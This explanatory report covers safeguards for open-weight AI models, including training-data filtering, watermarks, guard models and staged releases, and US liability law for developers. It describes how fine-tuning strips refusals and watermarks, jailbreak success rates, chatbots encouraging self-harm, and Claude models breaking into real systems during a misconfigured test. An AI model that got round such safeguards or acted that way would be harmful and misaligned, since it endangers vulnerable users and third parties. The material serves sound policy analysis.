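Filtering the training data avoids that problem, because there is no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then ran a simple word search for those terms on the training documents. About 92% contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then read the rest and separate the dangerous material from ordinary biology.

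The researchers erred on the side of removing too much. For the main phase of training, they discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents. They used the classifier only in a milder filter for the shorter final phase. The classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed for training. That share should fall for larger models, because the classifier processes the same amount of text however large the model is.

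They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. They gave the models a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models lacked the unwanted knowledge about as reliably as models with the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

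O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. To add the missing knowledge, an attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it, which is far more work than removing a safeguard from a model that already has the knowledge.

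It is still possible, though. That attack used 300 million tokens, about one 1,800th of each model's original training data, so the experiment doesn't show what a determined and well-funded attacker could do. The models were also small, and the researchers never trained them to act as chatbots or agents.

A more practical weakness is that a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. This is a realistic way to use a home model, since many local programs can search the web or the user's own files. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

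Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Specialist knowledge about pathogens takes up a small part of the training data, and most users never need it. Hacking, however, draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is both commercially valuable and open to misuse, so developers are unlikely to filter out the code that makes their models worth downloading. The bank email is even harder to prevent by filtering, since a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. Filtering is the most durable safeguard, but it offers little help against fraud and hacking, which account for much of the concern about open weights.

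Other safeguards are at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the published weights, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Developers might also regain some control by encrypting the weights so that they run only after an authorized unlocking step. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model, and it would remove much of the independence that makes people want open weights.

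### Deciding on a release when safeguards are removable

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, assumes that users can remove most safeguards. Tse and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes themselves before release and judge it by the worst version they can produce. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

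The developer then weighs where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could absorb the damage. These factors place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release green models in full, with ordinary documentation and testing. For yellow models, the framework recommends a limited or gradual release, perhaps to vetted researchers first, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. The developer should withhold red models. The developer also considers what the release adds to tools that are already available. According to the framework, a model that merely matches those tools adds little risk, but many small additions can add up to a large one.

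This is sensible advice, but the framework is voluntary and gives no numerical threshold for combining the four judgments. Two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of its approach but does not discuss how easily others could remove the model's refusals. By the framework's own reasoning, the important question was how dangerous the model would be without them. Testing by selected partners can help answer that question before release, but it makes the published model safer only if the developer acts on the answer.

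### Labels and watermarks

A hosted provider can mark what its model produces. The simplest mark is a label in the file's data, which disappears if someone takes a screenshot or copies the text. A watermark is part of the content itself. For text, the program that picks each token can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half, differently for each token, and slightly favor one half. Readers would notice nothing, but anyone with the key could count the favored tokens. Ordinary writing would use them about half the time. If watermarked text used them 70% of the time, a 200-token email would contain about 140 instead of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million emails.

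The program adds that kind of watermark, so a local user can avoid it by running a different program. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, where it survives the download. But Tse and colleagues report that users can remove it by fine-tuning the model or changing how it generates text. Bengio and colleagues add that fairly simple editing can remove or degrade such marks, and that people can forge them. A watermark is therefore weak evidence that a particular model wrote something, and a missing watermark doesn't show that the model didn't write it.

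Developers can also fingerprint a model, for instance by training it to give an odd reply to a secret question, which could show that a company built its product on that model. Fingerprinting wouldn't help a retired teacher who lost her savings to a fraudulent email, because investigators can't question a model on the fraudster's laptop. Even a perfect watermark in the email would identify only the model, so she would still need to find the sender.

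### What local app makers could add

The maker of a local app could restore some of the safeguards lost in a download by including a guard model, a small model that checks requests and answers as a hosted filter does. At the compression described earlier, a guard with 4 billion parameters takes up a little over 2 GB, so the main model on a 32 GB gaming card would have to be about 4 billion parameters smaller to make room. Checking every message would also slow the program down. Users can switch the guard off, but Tse and colleagues recommend it because it prevents accidental misuse and deters people without much skill.

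The app could also ask for confirmation before an AI agent sends a message or deletes a file, keep a log on the user's disk, and warn the user when the developer has published a corrected model. If the model comes inside a phone app, the app maker can replace it through an ordinary app update, which the model's developer cannot do.

These measures mainly help honest users. A patient who asks about a drug dose has no reason to turn off a warning, and a hospital will want a log that shows what went wrong. A fraudster will delete any logs or use a program that doesn't keep them, which leaves the victim with less evidence.

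### Hosted safeguards fail too

Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed, which makes these models a weaker standard of comparison. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, skilled attackers given ten tries could get past the safeguards about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and fifty tries would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

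Hosting a model lets the provider limit how many times someone can try to get around its refusals. The provider can notice that one account has made a dozen suspicious attempts and close it, or use the attempts to train a better filter. Someone with a downloaded model can keep trying without anyone noticing, or use a copy with the refusals removed.

Providers also make mistakes. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Although Anthropic controlled every part of the system, the models were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions, including filters and account checks. Anthropic did have records, and it agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,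 access to transcripts from the incidents and the periods around them. If the models had run on a stranger's server, those transcripts would exist only if the stranger had chosen to keep them.

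## Is the developer liable in the United States when its unmodified model injures a user?

The developer is probably liable if the user can prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The user may also have a product liability claim, but American courts have not settled whether a model is a product or whether giving one away counts as commercial distribution.

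*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) examines a simple case in which a developer publishes a model's weights without properly testing whether the model tends to encourage self-harm. A teenager downloads the model from a repository and chats with it, and it induces the teenager to self-harm. Nobody has modified the model or used it to attack anyone else, so there is no intervening criminal for the family to blame.

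State courts make most of the law that would apply, and it differs from state to state. Many judges rely on the Restatements, which are nonbinding summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges.

### Is a model a product?

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her son Sewell died by suicide. The company argued that product liability did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims go ahead.

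The judge accepted that courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. If a novel inspires a crime, the victim can't sue the publisher for selling a defective product. But the mother also complained about the app's design. She said it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

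This was an early ruling, made before either side had proved anything, and it doesn't bind other courts. Ramakrishnan calls the law unsettled and cites decisions on both sides:

| Case | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | Federal trial court, Florida | A chatbot app is a product, for claims about its design |
| *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) | Missouri Court of Appeals | A ride-hailing app is a product |
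| *Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023) | Federal trial court, California | Some design features of social media platforms are products |
| *Social Media Cases* (2023) | State trial court, California | Social media platforms are not products, but negligence claims can proceed |

The last ruling is closer to the traditional view. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models.

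A downloaded model looks more like a product than ChatGPT does. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) quotes a California court that described a product as a physical article that a manufacturer delivers to a consumer, and a service as human action or performance. A file of weights isn't a physical article, but the user receives and keeps it, and nobody at the developer performs any action afterward.

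The reasoning in *Garcia* is harder to apply to a downloaded model. Age checks and reporting tools belong to an app, and weights alone have neither. The family would have to base its claim on what the model wrote, which the developer would call expression. The family could reply that a tendency to encourage self-harm comes from training and shows up in many conversations, which makes it more like a design flaw than an idea in a novel. *Garcia* helps the family here but doesn't settle the matter. The judge counted human mannerisms as part of the design, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment.

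### When a free release counts as commercial

Even if a model is a product, product liability covers only commercial suppliers. Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" who supplies a defective one. A developer that released its model for free can therefore be covered, but only if it distributed the model as part of a business.

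Under Section 20(b), someone who gives a product away is a commercial distributor if they do it to promote the use of that product or some other commercial activity. For example, a drinks company that hands out free cans at a train station qualifies because it hopes people will buy the next one.

Companies that publish weights often have a similar motive. Ramakrishnan gives the example of "commoditizing the complement," which means making one product cheap or free to increase demand for another that people use with it. A company that rents out computers, for instance, gains customers when good models are free. He considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that such a release is a commercial distribution. The argument seems stronger when the developer also sells access to a hosted version of the same model, since the free copies help sell the paid service.

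If the developer had no such motive, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply. A university group that publishes a small model alongside a research paper would be an example. Two teenagers injured in the same way by equally defective models could therefore have different claims because the developers had different reasons for publishing the models. A large company's reasons are often easy to find in what it tells investors. A nonprofit with corporate sponsors is harder to classify, as is a start-up that has nothing to sell yet but hopes a popular free model will attract funding.

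Courts could avoid this problem by extending product liability to every release, commercial or not. Ramakrishnan advises against it because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, not just the original maker. He imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model, builds it into an application and puts it online for the public. The model's design defect is that it gives dangerous information even to users who have shown clear signs of suicidal intent. If the developer's non-commercial release counts as distribution, so does the hobbyist's, and the hobbyist becomes liable for a defect someone else created.

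A court could make an exception for the hobbyist. California courts extend strict liability to a distributor partly because it can press the manufacturer to make the product safer and can spread the cost of injuries along the chain, and the hobbyist can do neither. They also do so because the distributor may be the only party the victim can reach, which could be true of the hobbyist if the developer is abroad or has closed down. Ramakrishnan worries that courts would need many such exceptions, making the law hard to predict.

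### Careless testing and the design-defect test

Even if a court finds that the model is a product and that its release was commercial, the family still has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect means that an item differs from its intended design, as when one soda bottle has a hairline crack. The family is unlikely to prove this kind of defect, since every intact download is an exact copy of what the developer published. It would probably have to show that the design or the warnings were defective.

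Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Under California's standard jury instruction, the family must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the cost and disadvantages of that design would have been. The Restatement instead requires victims to identify a reasonable alternative design themselves, but Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted that rule.

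Strict liability for design defects is less strict than the term suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay that urges caution about expanding liability, corrects an earlier installment by explaining that the test for design defects has been closer to negligence since the 1998 Restatement. The family's main advantage in a state like California is that the developer has to justify the design.

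The test suits some complaints about AI well. A company's standing instruction that its chatbot please the user above all is a design choice, and jurors can easily imagine a different instruction. But the teenager's complaint is about testing. Training sets a model's weights through an automated search by trial and error, and Ramakrishnan describes the results as discovered more than designed. The developer may have intended a safe model and failed to notice that training had produced something else. He argues that asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" is then confusing, or at best a roundabout way to ask how much testing the developer should have done.

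The family could still propose an alternative, such as the same model with further training against encouraging self-harm. Open weights make this easier to demonstrate because an expert can download the model, do the extra training, and measure whether the dangerous behavior stops and which other abilities get worse. With a hosted model, the expert would probably need a court order to do this.

Bringing a weak design claim can damage a good negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors*, a California case over the Chevrolet Blazer, the court held that jurors could not find the car's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. Jurors who can't think of a better design for the model might therefore reject both claims, even if they believe the developer's testing was poor.

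The family could also claim that the developer failed to warn of the danger. Under the Florida law that the *Garcia* judge applied, this claim fails if the user didn't read the existing warnings. A teenager who gets a model through a local app may never see the page where its developer lists the risks. It can also be difficult to prove that the user would have followed an adequate warning, but some courts presume this.

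Sharkey points out that the duty to warn can continue after a sale if the seller learns, or should have learned, of a substantial risk. This could matter a good deal for open weights, because a developer that can't recall its model can still post a notice on the repository, although it may not know who has downloaded a copy or how to reach them.

### Negligence doesn't require a sale

A negligence claim avoids both unsettled questions. Under section 7(a) of another Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, people ordinarily have a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The duty doesn't depend on whether they sold anything, made a product or hoped for a profit. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence covers the teenager's case even if the developer published the model for purely charitable reasons.

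Courts can make exceptions to this duty on policy grounds, and a developer might ask for one because free models benefit the public. It might also argue that it lacked control after release. The *Garcia* judge found that Character Technologies had a duty because releasing its service created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. But the family's complaint is about testing, which the developer did control, so the argument about control should be weak here.

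The family then has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. California tells jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Hyperdimensional notes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. Jurors can compare a developer's testing with published safety frameworks, such as the one from Concordia AI and Z.AI. These frameworks don't bind a jury, but skipping a test that competitors routinely run would look bad to jurors.

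Ramakrishnan doubts that a developer would persuade a jury by saying that nobody could have predicted the model's behavior, because publishing something whose dangers can't be predicted or prevented may itself be careless. He compares this to medicine, where Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, told a court in 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health.

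Causation is probably the hardest part of the case. Besides showing that the developer tested too little and that its model induced the self-harm, the family has to show that proper testing would have prevented the injury. To do that, they must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model, added safeguards or withheld it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, argues that models are so opaque that victims will often be unable to prove this.

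Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This rule could help a family with strong evidence of poor testing, but it only gets the case to a jury, and the developer can still argue that the teenager was already ill. OpenAI has made that argument about a 16-year-old who died.

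It would be unusually easy to show which model was on the teenager's computer, since the family has the computer. Proving what the model wrote may be harder. If the program didn't save the conversation, an expert can run the same weights again, but the answers may differ because the program picks each token partly at random.

### Giving a model away does not bring immunity

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that liability shouldn't depend on whether a model is open. Many people in the open-source world assume that free software can't lead to liability, and Choi argues that this assumption has distorted the debate over open models. Critics spend their effort arguing that a given model isn't truly open source, as if being open source would protect its developer.

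Choi traces the supposed immunity to an old rule that protected charities. Patients injured by a charitable hospital often couldn't sue, on the theory that a lawsuit would take money from good works. American courts largely abandoned this rule during the twentieth century, partly because an injury is just as bad when the hospital means well. Choi applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that publishing a model can be generous and very useful to society, but that neither removes the ordinary reasons for requiring people to take care.

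An earlier article, Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares free code to donations of food and blood. If someone gives a food bank contaminated meat and a person falls ill, the donor's generosity makes no difference to liability under traditional judge-made law. Legislatures worried that this would discourage donations, so they created limited safe harbors. A 1996 federal law, for instance, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

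The comparison suggests that a developer that published a model for free starts with the same duty of care as any other, and that legislatures can protect such developers, with conditions, if society wants to. Hyperdimensional, which warns that liability could hinder innovation, agrees on the first point. It explains that no general law shields software makers, and that Section 230, the best-known internet immunity, covers websites for what their users post. Software companies have relied instead on a separate defense, contracts that disclaim liability, which developers of open-weight models also try to use through their licenses.

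The analogy with food is imperfect because a food donor can usually tell good meat from bad by following well-known rules, while nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model will encourage a vulnerable teenager to self-harm. Negligence law allows for this by requiring only the testing that a careful developer could reasonably have done.

### Which branch of law suits AI better?

Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, argues that courts have repeatedly adapted this area of law to new technology. Early in the twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* allowed an injured driver to sue a carmaker he had no contract with. Strict liability followed when mass production meant one mistake could injure thousands of people. She wants courts to stop asking whether a thing is tangible and to let claims proceed when it exposes society to grave and widespread harm, a test that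 a model with millions of users would easily meet.

Her other main argument is that AI companies need the threat of lawsuits to make them keep looking for harms after release, especially while there is little regulation. Drug companies learn about some side effects only after many patients have taken a drug, and the same threat gives them a reason to keep looking. Focusing on the product also spares victims from having to investigate a secretive company's internal practices.

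Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, a victim's lawyer can use the results as evidence that the company knew, and seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law creates this problem too, although careful testing at least counts in the developer's favor there. He proposes regulation that requires companies to investigate.

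Open weights weaken Sharkey's argument about information. A drug company hears from doctors, and OpenAI can study ChatGPT conversations, but a developer can't directly see what its model does on a teenager's laptop. Liability can still encourage the developer to test more before release and read bug reports afterward, but it can't produce the steady flow of evidence that Sharkey has in mind. Her flexible definition of a product also keeps the commercial-distribution requirement, so it wouldn't help a teenager whose model came from a university.

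Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly because it covers non-commercial releases and partly because it directs jurors to the developer's conduct. Choi also prefers to focus on conduct. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, he objects that product liability examines the AI system as an object and plays down the human work behind it. Ramakrishnan also argues that product liability gives too much weight to consumers' expectations and too little to bystanders. That objection has little force here, because the injured teenager is the consumer.

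The two sides have moved closer together. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey now argue that treating every form of AI as either a product or a service would usually be unworkable. They would use negligence for some applications and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for egregious behavior, such as a model encouraging a user's obvious psychotic delusions.

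If the developer is a business, it makes sense for the teenager to bring both a negligence claim and a product liability claim, since California and many other states allow this and the product liability claim may shift the burden of proof. Against a non-commercial developer, negligence is probably the only realistic claim.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The main test of these theories is now in California, where a judge brought together a group of lawsuits against OpenAI on February 3, 2026, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). There are twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI did too little safety testing before release.

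The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of eight of the cases from the motion that led to the consolidation order. Five of the eight are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. Four include claims that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a law meant to protect people. Showing such a violation can save a plaintiff from having to prove what reasonable care required.

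In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the suit while a state court considers the mother's death (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The decision was about which court should act first, so it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

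More suits followed in the autumn. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) also count five new private complaints. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, filed three suits that month, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

All of these suits, like *Garcia*, concern hosted services. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help the family of a teenager who had downloaded a model, but it wouldn't decide whether a free release is commercial, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a business. The plaintiffs can also accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene during the conversations, but the developer of a downloaded model could not have intervened.

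They also have better records. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

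## Is the developer liable in the United States when someone misuses the model?

The developer is usually not liable, although a strong claim could succeed. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless to release the model as it did, and that the attack would not have happened otherwise. The second requirement is likely to defeat most claims, because criminals have other tools and victims seldom learn which one the attacker used.

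Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, uses it to break into a hospital's network and shuts down the computers. The hospital loses $5 million in revenue, and a patient dies because doctors can't get a blood test result. The police never find the attacker, so the hospital and the patient's family sue the developer for negligence. Courts have little experience with such claims, and the nearest precedents involve anthrax, guns and internet services.

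### Does the developer owe strangers a duty?

The judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, often before the developer has to hand over any internal documents. The family starts in a good position because the ordinary duty of care also covers physical harm to strangers.

The hospital has a weaker claim because it lost only money. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The same limit would weaken the claim of the retired teacher who lost her savings to the fake bank email, and it could rule out many other fraud claims. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to some cases in which an AI agent itself acts as a thief or fraudster would, but current law doesn't.

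Judges can also limit the duty when the harm comes through someone else's misconduct. Under section 19 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, people can be negligent for giving others an opportunity to do wrong. But in comment h to that section, the American Law Institute notes that a lot of ordinary business does this. An eye-catching billboard will distract some drivers, and some people who buy cars will drive them badly. The institute thinks sending all such claims to juries would be troublesome, so it wants judges to consider first whether allowing a whole category of claims makes sense as public policy. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses.

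The developer will argue that publishing a model is ordinary business too. That argument is good when the model is small and writes emails, but much weaker when the model can build a complete cyberattack, because the possible harm is far greater and the developer has probably measured that ability.

Some people in the industry would rule out all such claims. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should attach only to applications that meet particular customers' needs, and never to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls exempting developers from all liability for misuse indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty in many situations.

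### The anthrax case

The family's best precedent is a Florida case. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to the company where Robert Stevens worked, and he died after inhaling it. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that poor security had let someone take it. She also alleged that samples had gone missing from an Army laboratory as early as 1992. The defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger and had no control over an unknown criminal.

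In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, Justice Anstead (2008) rejected that defense for a four-to-one majority of the Florida Supreme Court. In Florida, a person whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily has a duty of care, and the duty grows with the risk. Anstead also relied on section 302B of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which people may have to guard against crime if their own actions have exposed others to a high risk of it. Because the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, the widow didn't need to show any special relationship with them.

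A developer chooses to publish its model's weights and wants strangers to download them, whereas the laboratories never wanted anyone to take the anthrax. The developer would therefore find it hard to argue that it merely failed to stop someone else's crime.

But the ruling only let the widow's case go forward. The court assumed that her allegations were true and left causation for later, and courts in other states don't have to follow the ruling. A model is also less directly dangerous than anthrax. In *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc.*, a later Florida case about stolen drugs, one judge objected that the majority had misapplied the anthrax ruling. The judge reasoned that anthrax can kill anyone who touches it, while the drugs could hurt people only if someone misused them. The same is true of weights, so the objection would apply to them too, but the judge was in the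 minority.

A more important difference is that nobody benefits when anthrax leaves a laboratory, while millions of people may benefit from a published model. A judge reviewing the duty as a matter of public policy could reasonably give that difference a lot of weight.

### Gun makers and online services

Developers may prefer to compare themselves to gun makers, who have some protection even under ordinary negligence law. A Florida District Court of Appeal held that a wholesaler had no duty of care to a teacher whom a student shot with one of its guns, even if it could have added safety features. The gun had no defect, and the wholesaler had legally sold it to a licensed dealer. But the Florida Supreme Court has found a foreseeable zone of risk when a shop sells a gun to a drunk customer, according to a list of cases by the law firm Marshall Dennehey.

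A developer that lets anyone download its model knows nothing about the attacker. In that respect it is like the wholesaler, and unlike a shop assistant who can see that a customer is drunk. But the wholesaler sold to a dealer who had to follow rules about customers, while an open download usually involves no such check.

Gun makers' main protection is a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally bars lawsuits against them over gun crime. An exception allows suits against makers that "knowingly violated" a law on selling or marketing guns and thereby caused the harm, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains. Mexico tried to use this exception against seven manufacturers, arguing that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels.

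In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the statute barred Mexico's suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gun makers aided and abetted those sales. Reason's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning that manufacturers aren't accomplices of every independent shop they fail to stop from breaking the law.

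This ruling does little to help AI developers. It applies an immunity that Congress created to stop suits like Mexico's, as Kagan noted in a passage that CBS News reported, and Congress has given AI developers no similar immunity. If anything, the statute suggests that Congress didn't trust ordinary tort law to protect gun makers. The Court also had to decide whether the gun makers had aided a crime, which requires intent to help, whereas the patient's family only has to prove that the developer was careless.

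Online services have won two similar cases at the Supreme Court. In the first, the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack accused Twitter and other platforms of aiding and abetting terrorism. The Court held that creating a platform is no more blameworthy than creating email or cell phones, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family had complained mainly about the companies' failure to act, but identified no duty to cut off customers who used the services for illegal ends.

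The second case was about music piracy. Sony and other record labels sued the internet provider Cox because it kept serving customers who illegally shared songs. On March 25, 2026, all nine justices sided with Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the opinion, which Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes, a provider now shares liability for its customers' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement." Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability," Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reported.

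These cases favor a developer whose model has thousands of ordinary uses and who does nothing to encourage crime. Under the Cox test, that model isn't tailored to wrongdoing, though a version might be if someone removed its refusals and advertised it to hackers. But the cases interpret terrorism and copyright law, and they address when a company shares liability for a customer's wrong, not what reasonable care requires.

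The facts also differ from those in the Twitter and Cox cases, where the companies were still serving the wrongdoers and the plaintiffs wanted them to stop. The developer of a downloaded model has no service to cut off, so the family's complaint is about the decision to publish it. A model may also write the exploit itself, whereas Twitter only carried what terrorists wrote.

### What would a careful developer do before release?

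If the judge finds a duty, the jury decides whether the developer breached it by what it did before the release.

Testing is the easiest part to judge. A careful developer would test the model with its refusals removed, as Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend. A developer that tested only the version that refuses would have trouble justifying that choice. One that tested thoroughly and still missed something has a better defense because, as Ramakrishnan notes, people may discover the best ways to bring out a model's abilities only after its release.

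A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February and held back the larger ones because it worried about misuse. The US government agency NTIA's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that a staged release allows time for safety research and for risks to emerge before more people get access. If a model is good at hacking, the developer can give early access to the people who maintain important software so that they can fix flaws before the wider release. This would have helped the hospital only if someone had found and fixed the flaw in time and the hospital had installed the fix.

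Finally, the developer could withhold the weights and offer only a hosted version, or publish nothing. This gives the most protection but also deprives the public of the most benefit. To decide whether a careful developer would have withheld the weights, jurors need to know how much danger the release added and what benefits the public would have lost without it.

The added danger, called marginal risk, is what an open-weight model creates beyond what people can already do with other technology, including hosted models. NTIA uses this comparison so that the government doesn't restrict open-weight models more strictly than alternatives that are just as dangerous. In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Open-weight models can now build complete cyberattacks, which they couldn't do then, so a jury today would hear very different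 evidence.

Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a year with existing tools, and releasing a new model would raise the number to 110. If each attack costs $2 million, the marginal risk of the release is $20 million a year, the cost of the ten extra attacks. All 110 attacks would cost $220 million, but $200 million of that would occur without the release.

Judges often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If withholding the model would cost the public $50 million a year in lost benefits, the developer can reasonably publish it. But the developer is careless to skip a short delay that would cost $1 million and prevent five of the ten extra attacks, even though publishing the model is justified.

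Real juries won't have such neat numbers, and the benefits are especially hard to measure. NTIA lists several, including privacy, less market power for a few large companies, and a chance for people with fewer resources to take part in AI research. A hospital can use a local model without sending patient records to anyone. Ramakrishnan adds that researchers who study how models work internally usually need the weights. He also mentions effects that jurors could hardly weigh, such as spreading American technology abroad and giving foreign militaries better tools.

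In cybersecurity, the same ability can be both a risk and a benefit. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2024 statement by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that security experts generally agree that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. He considers it an open question whether this also holds for AI models.

When developers release similar models one after another, each release gives criminals better tools, so the marginal risk of the next one looks smaller. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability is therefore easier to sue than those that follow a few months later.

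### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Even if the jury finds the developer careless, the family has to prove factual cause. The family first has to show that the attacker used this model, and the best evidence of that is probably on a computer that nobody has found.

Next, the developer will argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a different tool. The family's answer depends a lot on when the attack happened. A victim attacked soon after the release of GLM-5.3 could have pointed out that its predecessor completed none of the 100 hacking tasks in Anthropic's test. This argument gets weaker as other developers publish models with similar hacking abilities.

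In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the release more likely than not caused the attack. In the earlier example, ten of the 110 attacks happened because of the release, so the chance that any particular attack was one of the ten is about 9%. Without better evidence, all 110 victims would lose, including the ten who were attacked only because of the release. Statistics alone would be enough only if the release had more than doubled the number of attacks.

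Evidence about the attacker could change that. Suppose the police arrest a beginner whose computer shows weeks of failure with older tools and then success with the new model. That would be a strong case, but it depends on finding the attacker.

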